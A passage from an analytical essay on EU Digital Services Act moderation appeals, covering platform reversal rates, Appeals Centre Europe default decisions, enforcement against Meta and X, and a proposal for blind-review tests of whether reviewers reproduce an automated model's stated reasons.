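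The entry describes the original decision, so it also doesn't show what happened on appeal. If the platform upheld the tenant's removal under clause 4, the database would still count it as a privacy violation.

### Appeals and reversals

According to the European Commission, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems by February 2026, two years after the DSA took full effect. Platforms had reversed 30% of these decisions, or almost 50 million.

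Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found a higher reversal rate by combining the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Those that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, fully or partly, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how it decided any of them. The two reversal rates cover different periods and possibly different platforms, so they don't show that reversals are becoming more common.

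Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions users complained about, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%, while the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate", but a higher rate does not necessarily mean worse moderation. A seller who appeals may have supplied a missing safety certificate, in which case the first decision was correct on the evidence available. YouTube's low rate could mean that its model is accurate, that many complaints are hopeless, or that its reviewers rarely contradict the model. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints, which fits the second explanation, but would also fit the third if its reviewers were too quick to call complaints unfounded.

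The outside bodies' figures look even less consistent until one separates the disputes they examined from those they couldn't.

| Figures for outside bodies | Period | Disputes | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of those closed |
| Maynard, all the largest platforms | July–December 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
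| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. Maynard's 85.5% probably includes many defaults too. A default means the platform didn't provide the content, so it doesn't show whether the platform applied its rule correctly.

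Defaults were most common in disputes about suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short description on the user's profile. In either case, a reviewer can't reproduce the platform's reason. A default win may also help the user very little, because the Centre's decisions don't bind platforms. The Centre often doesn't learn whether platforms have followed its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes from three campaign groups, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

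The Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could examine. The rate was 65% for rules on restricted goods, 48% for nudity and 43% for harassment, though the last figure comes from only 40 cases. These rates cover only disputes that users cared enough to pursue, but they do suggest where to look first for a rule that software applies badly. They would be a more reliable guide if the Centre also published how often it reached the same verdict as the platform under a different policy. It already plans to give users and platforms more information about its reasons.

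### A million removals

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 2% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those.

| | Posts |
|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000,000 |
| Never appealed | 980,000 |
| Appealed | 20,000 |
| Appealed and reversed | 6,000 |
| Appealed and upheld under the same main clause | 9,000 |
| Appealed and upheld under a different main clause | 5,000 |

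Suppose a platform's model removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 6,000. The platform can accurately report that it reversed 30% of appealed removals or only 0.6% of all removals, but neither figure measures how often the model was wrong. The model made 6,000 mistakes if every unappealed removal was correct, and 300,000 if those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeals can't narrow this range because nobody checked the other 980,000 posts.

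TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's coverage of the company's DSA report. For those roughly 98 million removals, an appeal is likely to be the first time a person looks at the post.

Platforms don't publish the figures in the last two rows of the table. The platform upheld 14,000 removals, or 70% of those appealed, but reviewers named the model's main clause in only 9,000 cases, or 45% of appeals. The 70% figure therefore overstates how often reviewers agreed with the model's reason. The other 5,000 people whose appeals failed had, like the tenant, argued against the wrong clause, and some of them might have won if the first notice had named the right one.

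Reversal rates can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the platform adds a box in which users can explain themselves. More people with good explanations appeal, so the share of removals appealed rises to 3% and the share of appeals that succeed rises to 40%. The platform now reverses 12,000 removals instead of 6,000. The model made the same decisions as before, and users found it easier to expose its mistakes, but a newspaper might report that the platform's moderation had become twice as bad.

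A small random sample would be far more informative than the 20,000 appeals. If blind reviewers removed the post under the same clause in 41% of 370 sampled removals, the platform could estimate that a reviewer would have kept the post or named another clause in roughly 590,000 of the million cases. That figure would not be a count of errors, because some of those cases would involve rules that support more than one answer, as the Reddit study suggests.

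### Enforcement against Meta and X

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether people can appeal at all. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The main defect, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules* (2025), was that the appeals did not appear to let users explain their case or provide evidence.

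This matters for the tenant, who could not have told a reviewer that the number was on the agency's website. A reviewer who saw only the post and clause 9 might well have reached the same decision as the model, because neither would have had that fact.

Meta avoided a possible fine by offering to change its reporting and appeals processes. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the changes legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Meta will also reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. The wider investigation continues, covering deceptive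 advertising and disinformation, the visibility of political content, and a tool for monitoring elections (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

The Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant. The Commission can open new proceedings, but *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that none are open on Meta's moderation or its handling of complaints. Ströbele Romero doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough for people whose accounts Meta has wrongly suspended, because Meta appears to partly automate its handling of complaints too. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will examine the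 new evidence and what role automation will play.

Attaching three files to an appeal helps only if a reviewer opens them, and Meta's reported commitments don't include publishing how often such evidence changes a decision or the clause it rests on. The Commission could learn much of this by asking Meta for a sample of appeals with attachments and each reviewer's recorded reasons.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X's complaints system in November 2025. It is examining whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove something they reported, whether X informs them of the outcome and their right to appeal, and whether the system is easy to use. It makes sense to enforce these basic requirements first, but a platform could meet all three and still uphold many removals for reasons its users never had a chance to answer.

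### What a platform would have to record and publish

The DSA already comes close to requiring platforms to measure whether reviewers reach the model's reasons. Under Article 15, platforms must publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. But the law doesn't define accuracy, so a platform can count the verdict on the tenant's post as accurate because a reviewer also removed the post, and ignore the change from clause 9 to clause 4.

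To measure agreement on reasons, the platform would need to run the blind test described earlier. For each sampled case, it would need to save the post and its context at the time of the decision, the rules then in force, and both sets of answers. If the user appeals, the platform should also record the final verdict and clause, and note any new evidence.

The platform could then publish the reproduction rate for each clause, the agreement between two human reviewers on the same posts, the sample size and the definition of a match. For appeals, it could also publish the share of upheld removals in which the main clause changed. None of these figures would reveal anyone's posts.

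The cost depends mostly on how much detail regulators want. Suppose a platform tests 370 removals under each of its ten clauses and an equal number of kept posts, or 7,400 posts in total. If two reviewers each spend three minutes on every post, the work takes 740 hours and costs €18,500 at €25 an hour. Repeating it in all 24 official EU languages would take about 17,800 hours, or ten to eleven full-time staff for a year, and cost €444,000. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's latest count of EU moderators was 64 higher than its previous one, so a large platform could afford this. In smaller languages, some clauses may have fewer than 370 removals, so the platform would have to test fewer posts and publish a wider margin of error.

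The DSA already exempts most small companies from its rules on complaints, outside bodies and the database. Extending the exemption to this test would be sensible.

The need to store removed posts is a stronger objection to the test than staff costs. Removed posts can contain private information, as clause 9 cases do by definition, and keeping copies exposes people to leaks. Some material is illegal to keep except under strict conditions, so the test would have to leave it out. But a platform that allows complaints for six months needs access to the post for that long anyway. If it kept a proper record of the content behind each suspension, it could send that record to Appeals Centre Europe, which might then examine thousands of disputes that now end in default.

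Reviewers would also bear part of the burden, because someone has to look at the violent images two more times solely for measurement. A platform could reduce this by testing the worst categories less often, or by using posts that two people already have to check.

Some of the work could begin with appeals, which people already review. The platform could show the reviewer the post, the rules and the user's comments, and hide the clause the model chose until the reviewer has chosen one. If choosing takes an extra 15 seconds, the 20,000 appeals in the example would need about 83 more hours a month. The results may not hold for removals that nobody appealed, but they would identify the 5,000 people whose removal is now based on a different clause. The platform could give each of them another chance to reply before it closes the case.
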